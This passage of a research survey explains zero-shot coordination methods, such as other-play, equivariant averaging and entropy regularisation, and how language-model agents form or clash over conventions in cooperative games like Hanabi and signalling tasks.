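If Alice hasn't bailed out, Bob then either guesses the animal or bails out for a reward of 1. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10.

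| Strategy | With own partner | With a partner who uses the opposite code |
|---|---|---|
| Use "on" and "off" as a code | 10 | −10 |
| Reveal the animal | 7 | 7 |
| Bail out | 1 | 1 |

The signal "on" can mean "cat" or "dog" equally well, so agents with randomly chosen codes score 0 on average with unfamiliar partners. An equivariant strategy cannot favor one code over the other, and the best such strategy is to reveal the animal directly.

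### Other-play

Hu and colleagues designed a training method called other-play to find such strategies. It needs a list of the game's symmetries. In every training episode, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling from this list, so it can't rely on its partner using the same labels. Other-play maximises

*J*ₒₚ(π) = E[ *J*(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ],

where φ₁ and φ₂ are independent random symmetries and φ₁(π₁) is agent 1's policy after relabelling.

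The three-action game has two symmetries: leave everything as it is, or swap the first two actions. For "both first", the four combinations of relabellings give

*J*ₒₚ = ¼(2 − 2 − 2 + 2) = 0.

The "both third" strategy gives 1 in every combination, so other-play favours the safe action. In the signalling game, using a code scores 0 and revealing scores 7.

Hu and colleagues illustrate other-play with a game of ten levers. Two players earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the nine earn 0.11 on average, so they do better if both pull the tenth, the only lever whose reward is unique. Agents trained with other-play did this and earned 0.9 with each other, even when they came from separate training runs. Self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed with strangers.

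The method's first large test was Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. The players build a stack of cards in each of five colours and give each other hints about colours and numbers. Renaming the colours changes nothing, which gives 120 symmetries. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and swapped their partners:

| Training | Own partner | New partner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
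| Standard method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard method with practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They scored 15.75 on average with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents of the same design, so a high cross-play score is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

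Some private signals survived other-play training. One agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't affect this signal, because it treats all colours alike, but an unfamiliar partner would be unlikely to guess it. Other-play removes only the arbitrary choices that depend on the symmetries it is given.

### Ties that other-play cannot settle

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method for designers who can agree on a training method but not on labels. Their argument assumes that only one policy is optimal under other-play, but Treutlein and colleagues show that there can be several. In their two-round lever game, "repeat" and "switch" are both optimal, but they are incompatible, and no relabelling turns one into the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that similar ties between optimal policies may explain why other-play agents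 in Hanabi scored over 8 points less with new partners than with their own.

Designers who train agents separately can use a shared tie-breaking function to choose compatible policies. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them with this function and keeps the one with the highest score. The function first replaces the labels in a game's history with numbers in order of appearance, so "left, left" and "right, right" both become "0, 0", while "left, right" becomes "0, 1". A network with fixed random weights then turns the history into a score. The scores are arbitrary, but all designers get the same ranking because they use the same function. In two small lever games, cross-play scores between different designers' agents came close to the theoretical best when each designer chose among up to 32 policies.

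Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a tie-break is optimal when designers share a method but not labels, though they still find an arbitrary tie-break unsatisfactory. A tie-break can also choose only among the policies that other-play finds. In their second lever game, one agent has an extra task, which distinguishes it from the other. Other-play then produces policies in which one particular agent changes levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues consider the choice of agent arbitrary and would prefer both agents to keep choosing at random, but no tie-break can select that policy because it scores lower under other-play.

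A stricter test would have designers share only the general idea of a method and each write their own program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, approximated this test for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers use as an alternative to Hanabi. They wrote 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as the network's design, its starting weights and how fast it learned. They trained each version eight times and discarded the 11 that scored below 5 in self-play. Agents from the same version scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85.

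This is good evidence that such details make little difference to other-play in Yokai. It is weaker evidence about independent programmers, because a single team wrote all the versions, and independent programmers might also interpret the description of the method differently.

### Networks that cannot break a symmetry

Other-play encourages an agent to treat equivalent situations alike but does not force it to. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build this requirement into the network. They run the network on every relabelled version of its input, translate each output back into the original labels, and average the results:

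*S*(ψ)(*x*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ *g*⁻¹ψ(*gx*).

Here ψ is the original network, *x* is its input, and the sum covers all relabellings *g* in the set *G*. The average is equivariant under *G* if *G* is a group, which requires, among other things, that applying any two of its relabellings in a row gives a relabelling that is also in *G*.

Suppose an agent in the three-action game has learned that its actions are worth 2, −2 and 1 with a partner who always chooses the first. Swapping the first two actions gives −2, 2 and 1. The average of the two sets is 0, 0 and 1, so the agent chooses the third, safe action. If the network instead stored only the probabilities 1, 0 and 0, the average would be ½, ½ and 0. The agent would then choose randomly between the first two actions and earn nothing on average. Averaging therefore prevents symmetry breaking but doesn't guarantee a good policy.

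The method also works on agents that have already finished training. Muglich and colleagues tried it in Hanabi with 10 of the 120 colour relabellings:

| Agents | Cross-play before averaging | Cross-play after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Averaging leaves a fully equivariant network unchanged, so the improvement in the third row shows that other-play hadn't made its agents fully equivariant. But most of the gap between self-play and cross-play remained, which suggests that incompatible colour codes were only part of the problem.

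### Symmetries that nobody has listed

Other-play and averaging both need a list of symmetries, which is hard to compile for a large task. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, use a program to find suitable relabellings and adopt a looser definition of symmetry. An expected return symmetry may change the game itself, but it must turn every policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one. All these policies keep a fixed amount of random exploration.

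Suppose "both left" gives a reward of 1 immediately, while "both right" gives the same reward one step later. Swapping left and right changes the game, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry. But both conventions give the same total reward, and strangers can still choose different ones, just as they do in the matching game.

To find such relabellings, the program first trains several policies in self-play. In one version of the method, it then swaps two actions and trains a small network to relabel the observations so that the policies still score well. Other-play then uses the relabellings that best preserve the score as its symmetries.

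In Hanabi, agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method scored 4.02 with new partners. Agents trained with other-play scored 8.61 when it used all 120 colour relabellings and 21.64 when it used 11 learned relabellings. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 in all three cases. Learned relabellings can apparently prevent clashes unrelated to colour.

The results were much worse in an OvercookedV2 kitchen. Scores with unfamiliar partners (cross-play) rose only from 6.7 to 15.8, while scores with familiar partners (self-play) fell from 162 to 28.

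Looser symmetries do not break every tie either. In the two-round game with two levers, "repeat" and "switch" are still incompatible. But with three levers, agents that match in the first round repeat their choice, and agents that don't match both move to the lever that neither has pulled, so they always succeed in the second round.

### Preparing for partners who already have conventions

Symmetry-breaking augmentations instead use relabelling to train an agent to adapt to its partner's conventions. The agent trains with partners that already follow conventions and no longer learn, and the method relabels these partners at random between episodes. A partner that uses "on" for "cat" in one game may use it for "dog" in the next. If a game is long enough, the agent can work out which version of the partner it has met and adapt.

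Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the ten-lever game, an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1. That is the best reply to partners who never pull the tenth lever, but it earns 0.11 on average. Other-play earns 0.9 because both partners pull the tenth lever, which avoids an arbitrary choice among the other nine. Augmentation therefore suits an agent that will meet partners with existing conventions, while other-play suits partners who all train the same way.

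*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents without relabelling. Each agent learns as if its partner's past actions came from a fixed reference policy, such as random play, while future actions come from the policy it is learning. In the signalling game, Bob learns nothing about the animal from a random "on", so Alice does better to reveal the animal. Training can then repeat with the new policy as the reference, which lets agents build up signals in a fixed order instead of by chance.

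In three-player Hanabi, the first level of off-belief learning scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for other-play. Off-belief learning has trouble when the game gives agents no information to build on. According to the work on expected return symmetries, it fails in the three-lever game, where agents that assume a random partner keep choosing at random themselves.

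### Enough randomness leads to one policy

Entropy regularisation rewards agents for keeping their choices random. In two-action games, a high enough temperature prevents any convention from forming. Forkel and colleagues prove a similar result for every Dec-POMDP.

Their theorem concerns agents that store a separate number for every action after every possible history and turn these numbers into probabilities with softmax. Training changes the numbers, θ, in the direction

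∇*J*(π) + α E[ Σ γᵗ ∇Ent(π(· | τₜ)) ],

where Ent is the entropy of the agents' choices after the history τₜ, γ discounts later steps, and α, the entropy coefficient, determines how much randomness counts. The theorem states that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold α′. For any α above it:

1. there is exactly one policy at which training comes to rest;
2. this policy is equivariant under all symmetries of the game;
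3. training that follows the direction exactly and continuously converges to this policy from any starting point.

Training has only one resting point, so the equivariance follows. Relabelling a game by one of its symmetries maps resting points to resting points, which means a single resting point must stay unchanged. There is only one because a very high α makes the reward almost irrelevant. Without the reward, training could only come to rest at completely random play, and a small influence from the reward moves this point without splitting it into several.

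The theorem assumes exact, continuous training, but real programs take finite steps and estimate the direction from samples. An earlier version of the paper claimed that such training also converges. Forkel and colleagues withdrew this claim in an erratum after finding a mistake in the proof, though they still believe it is true. If training with finite steps does converge, the theorem implies that it must converge to the same equivariant policy. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because they don't store a separate number for each history.

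The kind of entropy reward also matters. A common alternative, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, also rewards agents for reaching situations where they can act more randomly. Suppose that a reward of 2 in the three-action game leads to an extra round with ten actions that all earn nothing. Agents can act more randomly there, so raising the entropy coefficient gives them a stronger reason to break the symmetry.

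The threshold for the three-action game can be calculated directly. Suppose both players choose each of the first two actions with probability *x*. If one player then favours the first over the second by a small amount *d*, the first action earns the partner 4*d* more than the second. Under softmax, the partner then favours the first action by 4*xd*/α. This is less than *d* if α is above 4*x*, so preferences die out. At the resting point, the third action is e^(2*x*/α) times as likely as each of the others. When α equals 4*x*, this ratio is √e, which gives *x* = 0.27 and a threshold of about 1.10. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, the threshold was between 1.0 and 1.2.

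Just above the threshold, both players still act quite randomly. They choose the third action only 45% of the time and earn 0.70 on average. But after training, each agent can switch to always taking its most likely action, which in this game is the third, so the pair earns 1. In general, an agent's most likely action at the resting point is the one that earns most with partners who still act randomly.

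### The results in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks and independent PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The table shows Hanabi scores for agents that always take their most likely action. The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five players.

| Players | Coefficient 0.01: own partners | Coefficient 0.01: new partners | Higher coefficient: own partners | Higher coefficient: new partners |
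|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a more complicated method related to off-belief learning. A different network design raised the five-player score with new partners to 23.59.

Each result comes from only four or five training runs. The two-player score at 0.01 is particularly uncertain, because another four runs, apparently with the same settings, scored 22.78 instead of 15.45. The results for larger teams are more convincing, because agents trained at 0.01 failed almost completely with new partners.

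A high coefficient alone did not ensure that agents were compatible, because errors in the critic's estimates could still break the symmetry. With a coefficient of 0.05, cross-play scores fell from 24.48 to 16.18 and then to 7.94 as training relied more on the critic, while self-play scores stayed above 24. When training did not rely on the critic, both scores dropped to about 15. Networks without memory also needed much higher coefficients to become compatible.

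The theorem guarantees that all runs reach the same policy, but not that outsiders will understand it. For example, the rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" is also equivariant. If every run learned it, cross-play scores would be high, but a person playing with the agents would still be confused.

### When randomness prevents coordination

Some tasks require a precision that agents can't learn while they act randomly. In the signalling game, revealing the animal is worthwhile only if Bob then guesses correctly. At a coefficient of 8, which is close to the threshold, Bob follows the softmax rule and names a revealed animal correctly 71% of the time, names the wrong one 6% of the time and otherwise bails out. This earns 6.8 on average before the penalty for revealing. If the penalty is 3, Alice can expect 3.8, which is more than the 1 for bailing out.

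If revealing reduces the reward by 8, Alice's expected return from revealing is −1.2, so she learns to bail out. Revealing is still the best equivariant policy, because with a reliable Bob it would earn 10 − 8 = 2. Bob is reliable enough during training only if the coefficient is below about 4, but at that level the agents form a private code, so no coefficient gives the best equivariant policy. Taking the most likely action after training doesn't help, because Alice's most likely action is now to bail out.

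Yokai seems to have a similar problem. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with coefficients so high that the agents no longer learned to play well. In Overcooked, by contrast, cross-play performance sometimes kept improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1.

High entropy can also lead agents to the wrong equivariant policy. Suppose two players earn 3 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and 0 otherwise. With a partner who chooses at random, the first two actions each earn 1 on average and the third only 0.67, so the agents learn to favour the first two equally. If they then choose between their two most likely actions at random, they earn 1.5 on average, whereas always choosing the third would earn 2.

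In practice, two learned probabilities are almost never exactly equal. If an agent takes its most likely action, a tiny training error would therefore determine which of the first two actions it takes, making the final choice arbitrary again.

### The price of avoiding a convention

Agents that avoid symmetry breaking often give up reward that a shared convention would earn. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often they meet strangers. Suppose everyone trains their agents in the same way, and each agent meets its own training partner in a share *m* of encounters and strangers in the rest. If the agents follow conventions, each pair has settled on its own at random. In the three-action game, following a convention earns 2*m* on average and the safe action earns 1, so the convention is better if *m* is above one half. The same calculation gives these results for the other games:

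| Game | Convention: own partner | Convention: strangers | Best equivariant policy | Convention is better if *m* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Signalling, revealing costs 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Signalling, revealing costs 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Ten levers | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Matching game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the matching game, avoiding a convention has no benefit on average. An agent that tosses a coin averages 0.5 with any partner, while an agent that always goes left also averages 0.5 with strangers but earns 1 with its own partner. Avoiding conventions helps only when the game has an option that doesn't depend on labels and is better than a coin toss, such as a safe action or a way to reveal information.

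If strangers shared a strong enough bias towards the same arbitrary action, self-play agents would do better than cautious ones even when paired with strangers. In the three-action game, two strangers with conventions earn more than 1 on average if they agree over 75% of the time, which happens when more than about 85% of training runs settle on the same action. Agents trained with other-play can't benefit from such a bias, because they are trained as if all relabellings were equally likely.

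The loss in self-play score from avoiding arbitrary conventions varies widely between larger tasks. In two-player Hanabi, the higher entropy coefficient lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points, so there must be an excellent way to play that treats all colours alike. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen, training with expected return symmetries lowered the self-play score by over 80%.

### Breaking the tie during the encounter

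Agents can avoid some of this loss if they can agree on a choice after they meet. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards. They have seven steps to prepare before each makes a private choice. No card is safer or more distinctive than the others, so agents with equivariant policies and no signal from each other can only choose at random, and they succeed 20% of the time.

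Ordinary self-play agents always succeeded with the partners they had trained with, but did no better than chance with strangers. Agents trained with other-play did no better than chance even with their own training partners. Raising the entropy coefficient, even to 100,000, didn't help agents coordinate with strangers either.

A method called MATE adds two things to other-play. Each agent sees which parts of the scene its partner's network gave most weight to in the previous step, much as people can follow each other's gaze. An extra training term encourages each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents gradually focused on the same card and then chose it. They succeeded 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with partners they hadn't trained with.

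MATE's agents could see their partner's attention, which gave them an advantage over the other methods, so comparing different versions of MATE is more informative. Agents that saw their partner's attention but trained without the extra term did no better than chance, so seeing it wasn't enough on its own. Agents trained without other-play always succeeded with their own partners but did no better than chance with strangers, which suggests that they relied on private conventions.

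MATE agents still share a convention, because they have all learned to treat attention as an invitation to choose the same card. But this convention doesn't favour any particular card, and agents from every training run learned compatible versions of it. It also depends on things that an unfamiliar partner may lack. Both agents must be able to share their attention, and training requires a program that identifies the relevant objects.

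The benefit was smaller in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one agent can see the recipe. MATE scored 132 with new partners, compared with 117 for other-play and 125 for the best high-entropy agents, a difference within the margin of error. The agents' fields of view overlapped only about two thirds of the time, so they often couldn't see what their partner was attending to.

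## Conventions among language-model agents

Unlike agents that start from random weights, language models start with similar background knowledge. Developers train them on much of the same text, which includes many alphabetical lists, traffic rules and articles on game theory. A model may therefore favour one of two equally good options before the first round.

Most language-model agents adapt without any change to their weights, unlike the grid-world models that Mao and Perrault trained with reinforcement learning. The agent chooses an action based on a prompt that describes the game, the agent's role and perhaps the last few rounds. It retains what it learns about a partner only while that information stays in the prompt.

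Swapping "left" and "right" in the prompt for a symmetric game leaves the payoffs unchanged, but a language model may respond differently to the new wording. If all copies of a model favour the same word, this shared bias helps them in a matching game but makes them clash in an XOR game, unless something in the prompt distinguishes them.

### Opposite codes for the same light

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on nine small cooperative games. A text agent reads the situation and replies with an action, while a code agent reads only the rules and writes a Python program that plays both seats, so two programs can swap partners as two trained teams can. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that their partners would come from independent developers and asked for policies that would score well with those partners.

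The researchers looked most closely at the version of the cat-and-dog signalling game in which revealing the animal reduces the payoff by 5. Alice and Bob earn 10 if they share a code, −10 if their codes are opposite and 5 if Alice reveals the animal. Using a code therefore has a higher expected payoff than revealing the animal only if strangers agree on the code more than 75% of the time.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then chose "light on" to mean the cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code the natural one because a light works as a warning and a dog is something to warn about, and it never considered bailing out.

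Code agents from five models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

Programs by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 worked well with other programs by the same model, so each of these models has a fairly stable convention, but the two conventions differ. Pairs of programs from different models earned, on average, about what Bob would earn by ignoring the light and guessing. The middle column is uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of programs per model.

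Text agents had trouble coordinating even with copies of themselves. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times and counted its choices. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so Bob could not learn from it which animal was there. This is probably because a text agent sees only one animal at a time, and turning the light on seems a sensible way to signal either one. A code agent has to write down both cases and would notice the conflict. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy for strangers, which is to reveal the animal as Alice and to bail out as Bob after seeing only a signal.

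### The pull of alphabetical order

Many code agents built their codes by putting the animals and the signals in order, then matching them by position. Cat comes before dog, and "on" before "off", so "on" means cat. Other programs treated off and on as 0 and 1, which makes "off" mean cat. Strict alphabetical order would also put "off" first, so agents that agree to sort both lists may still sort them differently. In German, the order of the animals also reverses, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

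The habit works well, though, when all the agents sort the same way. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can play A or C to tell the partner which. Either code earns 10 if both players use it, and a safe action, B, earns 8. Code agents from different models scored 9.5 on average because nearly all of them paired A with 1 and C with 2. Other-play would choose B, because it treats the two codes as interchangeable.

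A standout label is useful as a focal point only if no other focal point competes with it. In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order, and the average score between different models fell to 6.5. Hayler and colleagues built further games around this conflict. In one, one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, while another is marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher reward.

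Rewording the cat-and-dog game without changing its payoffs also changed how the models played. When the signals became a red light and a blue light, GPT models revealed the animal more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think revealed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B bail out even more often. Qwen and OLMo, both small models, had seemed to understand the game best, but their good play depended partly on its wording.

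Models can also import conventions from human players. In a small version of Hanabi, a common failure occurred when a hint's receiver assumed the "Good Touch Principle", a rule that hinted cards are cards to play, but its giver did not. In another game, one player shows a card from their own hand to point to a card in their partner's hand, and the two can coordinate using only associations they already share. A red card suggests a red card, and a card that resembles none of the likely candidates suggests the odd one out. Text agents did about as well as people, who succeed 75% of the time. Code agents did poorly because they relied on sorting and list positions.

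*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares the focal points of language models with those of people. It reuses 28 multiple-choice questions from experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players succeed if they give the same answer. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players agree, multiplied by the number of options, so players who choose at random score about 1. The main comparison covers Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, and two GPT-oss models.

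When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When both were told to coordinate, people improved and the models lost their lead. The models stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depend on cultural knowledge. They tended to favour central options or choose by position in the list, which is a poor guide for strangers who may see the list in a different order. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to people raised the models' agreement to the human level or above, while asking for the most salient option made little difference.

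### Whether more reasoning helps

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps a model coordinate with a stranger. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues report that longer reasoning more often led the model to invent a convention and assume that its partner must share it. They see the same trend in Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 at low, medium and high effort lie within the margin of error.

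Newer models moved the other way. The table shows how often each, as Alice, revealed the animal.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol at its best revealed far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which revealed in about three quarters of cases. General ability is evidently a poor predictor of how often a model reveals.

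Aharon and colleagues also found no gain from more reasoning on the focal-point questions. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. Long reasoning can produce a more convincing argument for one of several equal options without breaking the tie between them.

### A written rule against arbitrary choices

Hayler and colleagues apply the idea behind other-play to prompts. Developers who build their agents separately would all add the same short text to their prompts, a "coordination-friendly definition" that states general principles and mentions no particular game.

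In their handwritten version, the agent must reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It has to check whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one it has in mind, and whether two symmetric players could swap the roles it assumes. If either is true, it should choose a different action. This is roughly the test for an equivariant policy in ordinary language, and the model has to find the symmetries itself.

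In the cat-and-dog game, the definition worked almost perfectly, raising the average score of code agents from different models from −0.5 to 4.5. In a later test, text agents based on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played in all 16 combinations of seats. They averaged 3.3 without the definition and 4.3 with worked examples from other games. With the definition, they averaged exactly 5 in every combination. Each combination played only five games, but the same result in all 80 games is unlikely to be luck.

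The same definition made agents too cautious in a game that repeats the signalling problem for ten rounds with the same partner. If Bob guesses at random in the first round and both players then keep to whatever code the result implies, they earn 100 half the time and 80 otherwise, or 90 on average. Revealing every time earns 50. Without the definition, text agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and those based on GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both scored 50 because they revealed in every round and never built a code.

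In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the definition lowered the average score between different models' programs from 9.5 to 7.1 because it steered agents away from the alphabetical code they already agreed on. It also made it harder for agents to settle on roles in Brittle Bridge, where two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it, so one has to go first. With the definition, text agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast failed 30% of the time instead of 14%, as each waited for the other. However, these failures were much less severe, because standing still carries a far smaller penalty than a collapse.

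Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution less harmful than too little, since clashing conventions can be catastrophic. That is reasonable for one meeting between strangers who have a safe option, but less persuasive for ten rounds with the same partner, where one bad guess does less harm than a lasting refusal to commit.

They also used a program to search for better wording. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, and the program kept those that helped Grok 4.1 Fast's code agents in the cat-and-dog and bridge games. The winning text is about a third as long as the handwritten one, with advice to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. Grok 4.1 Fast's text agents did better with it than with the handwritten text, and it brought modest gains when different models played together. Neither text raised scores in the small version of Hanabi.

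### Deriving roles from the situation

An agent that rejects every role that could be swapped cannot solve the XOR game. *Theory of Scene* (September 2026) starts from this problem. Its agents share a language model, act at the same time and cannot communicate, but each has a public label such as "Leader" or "Follower". The labels distinguish the agents but do not determine which agent does what.

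The method is a set of instructions that has the agent fill in four fields before it acts:

1. It describes the current situation.
2. It decides whether the labels and the situation already divide the work or leave it overlapping.
3. It works out what each target needs: all agents at once, only one agent, or several stages in turn.
4. It derives a division of labour for the whole team and takes its own part.

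Two agents can coordinate by putting the balls in the same order. If they must collect different balls, the Leader takes the first and the Follower takes the second. If a ball needs both agents, both go to the first.

The main test, DivvyBench, gives two agents eight targets and ten steps. In the competitive version, an agent gets a target only if its partner chooses a different one. In the cooperative version, both agents must choose the same target to get it. The mixed version contains targets of both kinds. All agents used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and each version was run for 150 episodes.

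| Instructions | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then act (ReAct) | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Coordination-friendly definition | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

*Theory of Scene* calculates that agents with identical policies can finish the competitive version without a collision at most 27% of the time. But ten steps leave room for six collisions, so two agents that chose at random among the remaining targets would succeed 98% of the time. Three of the four methods did much worse than that because both agents had the same preferences. Random choice would almost never complete the cooperative version, however, with a success rate below 0.1%. The Theory of Scene method handles both versions with the same set of instructions.

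When the researchers gave both agents the same description and removed the randomness from the model's choices, success in the competitive version dropped to 0.7%, as one would expect from Angluin's result for identical processors. Labeling the agents A0 and A1 brought it back to 93%.

The agents also need a shared ordering. When each saw the targets listed in a different order, ReAct's competitive success rose to 95% and its cooperative success fell to zero, because each agent took the first item on its own list. Theory of Scene still reached 93% in the cooperative version. In most decisions, its agents now sorted the targets by name, which gave them a common rule, although alphabetical order had hindered strangers in the cat-and-dog game.

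Two established tests gave similar rankings. In GovSim, five agents harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Agents using Theory of Scene sustained the resource for 85% of the rounds on average, compared with 59% for those given the coordination-friendly definition and 32% for those that predicted the others. Caution suits that task, which may be why the definition did better there than most alternatives. In Overcooked, pairs using Theory of Scene delivered 3.7 dishes per episode, compared with 3.1 for pairs that predicted their partner and 2.3 for pairs given the definition.

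Both agents in these teams followed the same instructions for deriving a division, an advantage that strangers lack. Fairer tests gave the two agents different instructions or different models, but never both. When one agent used Theory of Scene and the other used ReAct, pairs succeeded 97% of the time across the three versions. When both used Theory of Scene but one ran on Gemma-4-26B, they always succeeded.

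### Predicting a copy of oneself

*Theory of Scene* argues that predicting a partner's action and responding to it fails when the partner is a copy of the agent. Suppose two copies can each take the red ball or the blue one. Each predicts that the other will take red, so both take blue and collide. Their predictions are wrong because both copies made the same prediction and acted on it.

In the cooperative version of DivvyBench, agents that predicted their partner's choice were right more than 90% of the time, but ReAct agents, which made no predictions, did better. In the competitive version, the predicting agents were right only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't improve their accuracy. The researchers then gave the predicting agents the two fields from Theory of Scene that describe roles and tasks. Competitive success rose from 73% to 89%, but cooperative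 success fell from 87% to 69% because each agent still acted on its private prediction.

Hayler and colleagues found something similar when they told text agents that their partner was an identical copy. A model that consistently treated the same code as natural could have used this information to earn 10 every time. GPT-5.2 instead cut its rate of revealing from about 75% to 5% and relied on a shared code, but it had no consistent code and turned the light on for both animals.

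A larger comparison shows that the difficulty isn't universal. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) had copies of 13 models play single rounds of two-player games with two to ten actions. The prompt told each copy that its partner ran the same model. A score of 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest payoff, and −1 is the worst joint result. In the matching and XOR games, 0 corresponds to independent random choice, but in other games it can be easy to exceed.

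Copies generally did better than chance when they had to match, but several open-weight models did far worse than chance when they had to differ. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 2 9B all scored below −0.5 when they had to differ, which in the XOR game would mean succeeding less than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for two coin flips. Model size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two leading commercial models in the study, scored at least 0.86 in both kinds of game, which would be a success rate of at least 93% in the XOR game.

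Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of any signal or player number that could break the tie. But in their procedure the copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and those numbers are enough to break a tie between two copies. The stronger models may have used them, for example by giving the first action to Player 1. Rerunning the experiment with identical prompts for both copies would show whether they did, because identical policies can't do better than the coin toss.

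The study also had the open-weight models play games between two teams of two or three interchangeable agents. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B stayed above the baseline in most games with two actions, but nearly all scores fell below it in games with three. The researchers left out the commercial models because of the cost, so the results don't show whether those would also fail in teams.

### Naming games in a population

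A group of language models can also reach a convention through repeated meetings. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. In each meeting, both agents chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained its last five meetings and described a game between two players, without mentioning a larger group. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting, so no letter could gain an advantage from its position.

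Every group of agents converged on a single letter, whether the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds of the whole population. Groups also reached agreement when they had up to 200 agents or chose from lists of up to 26 letters.

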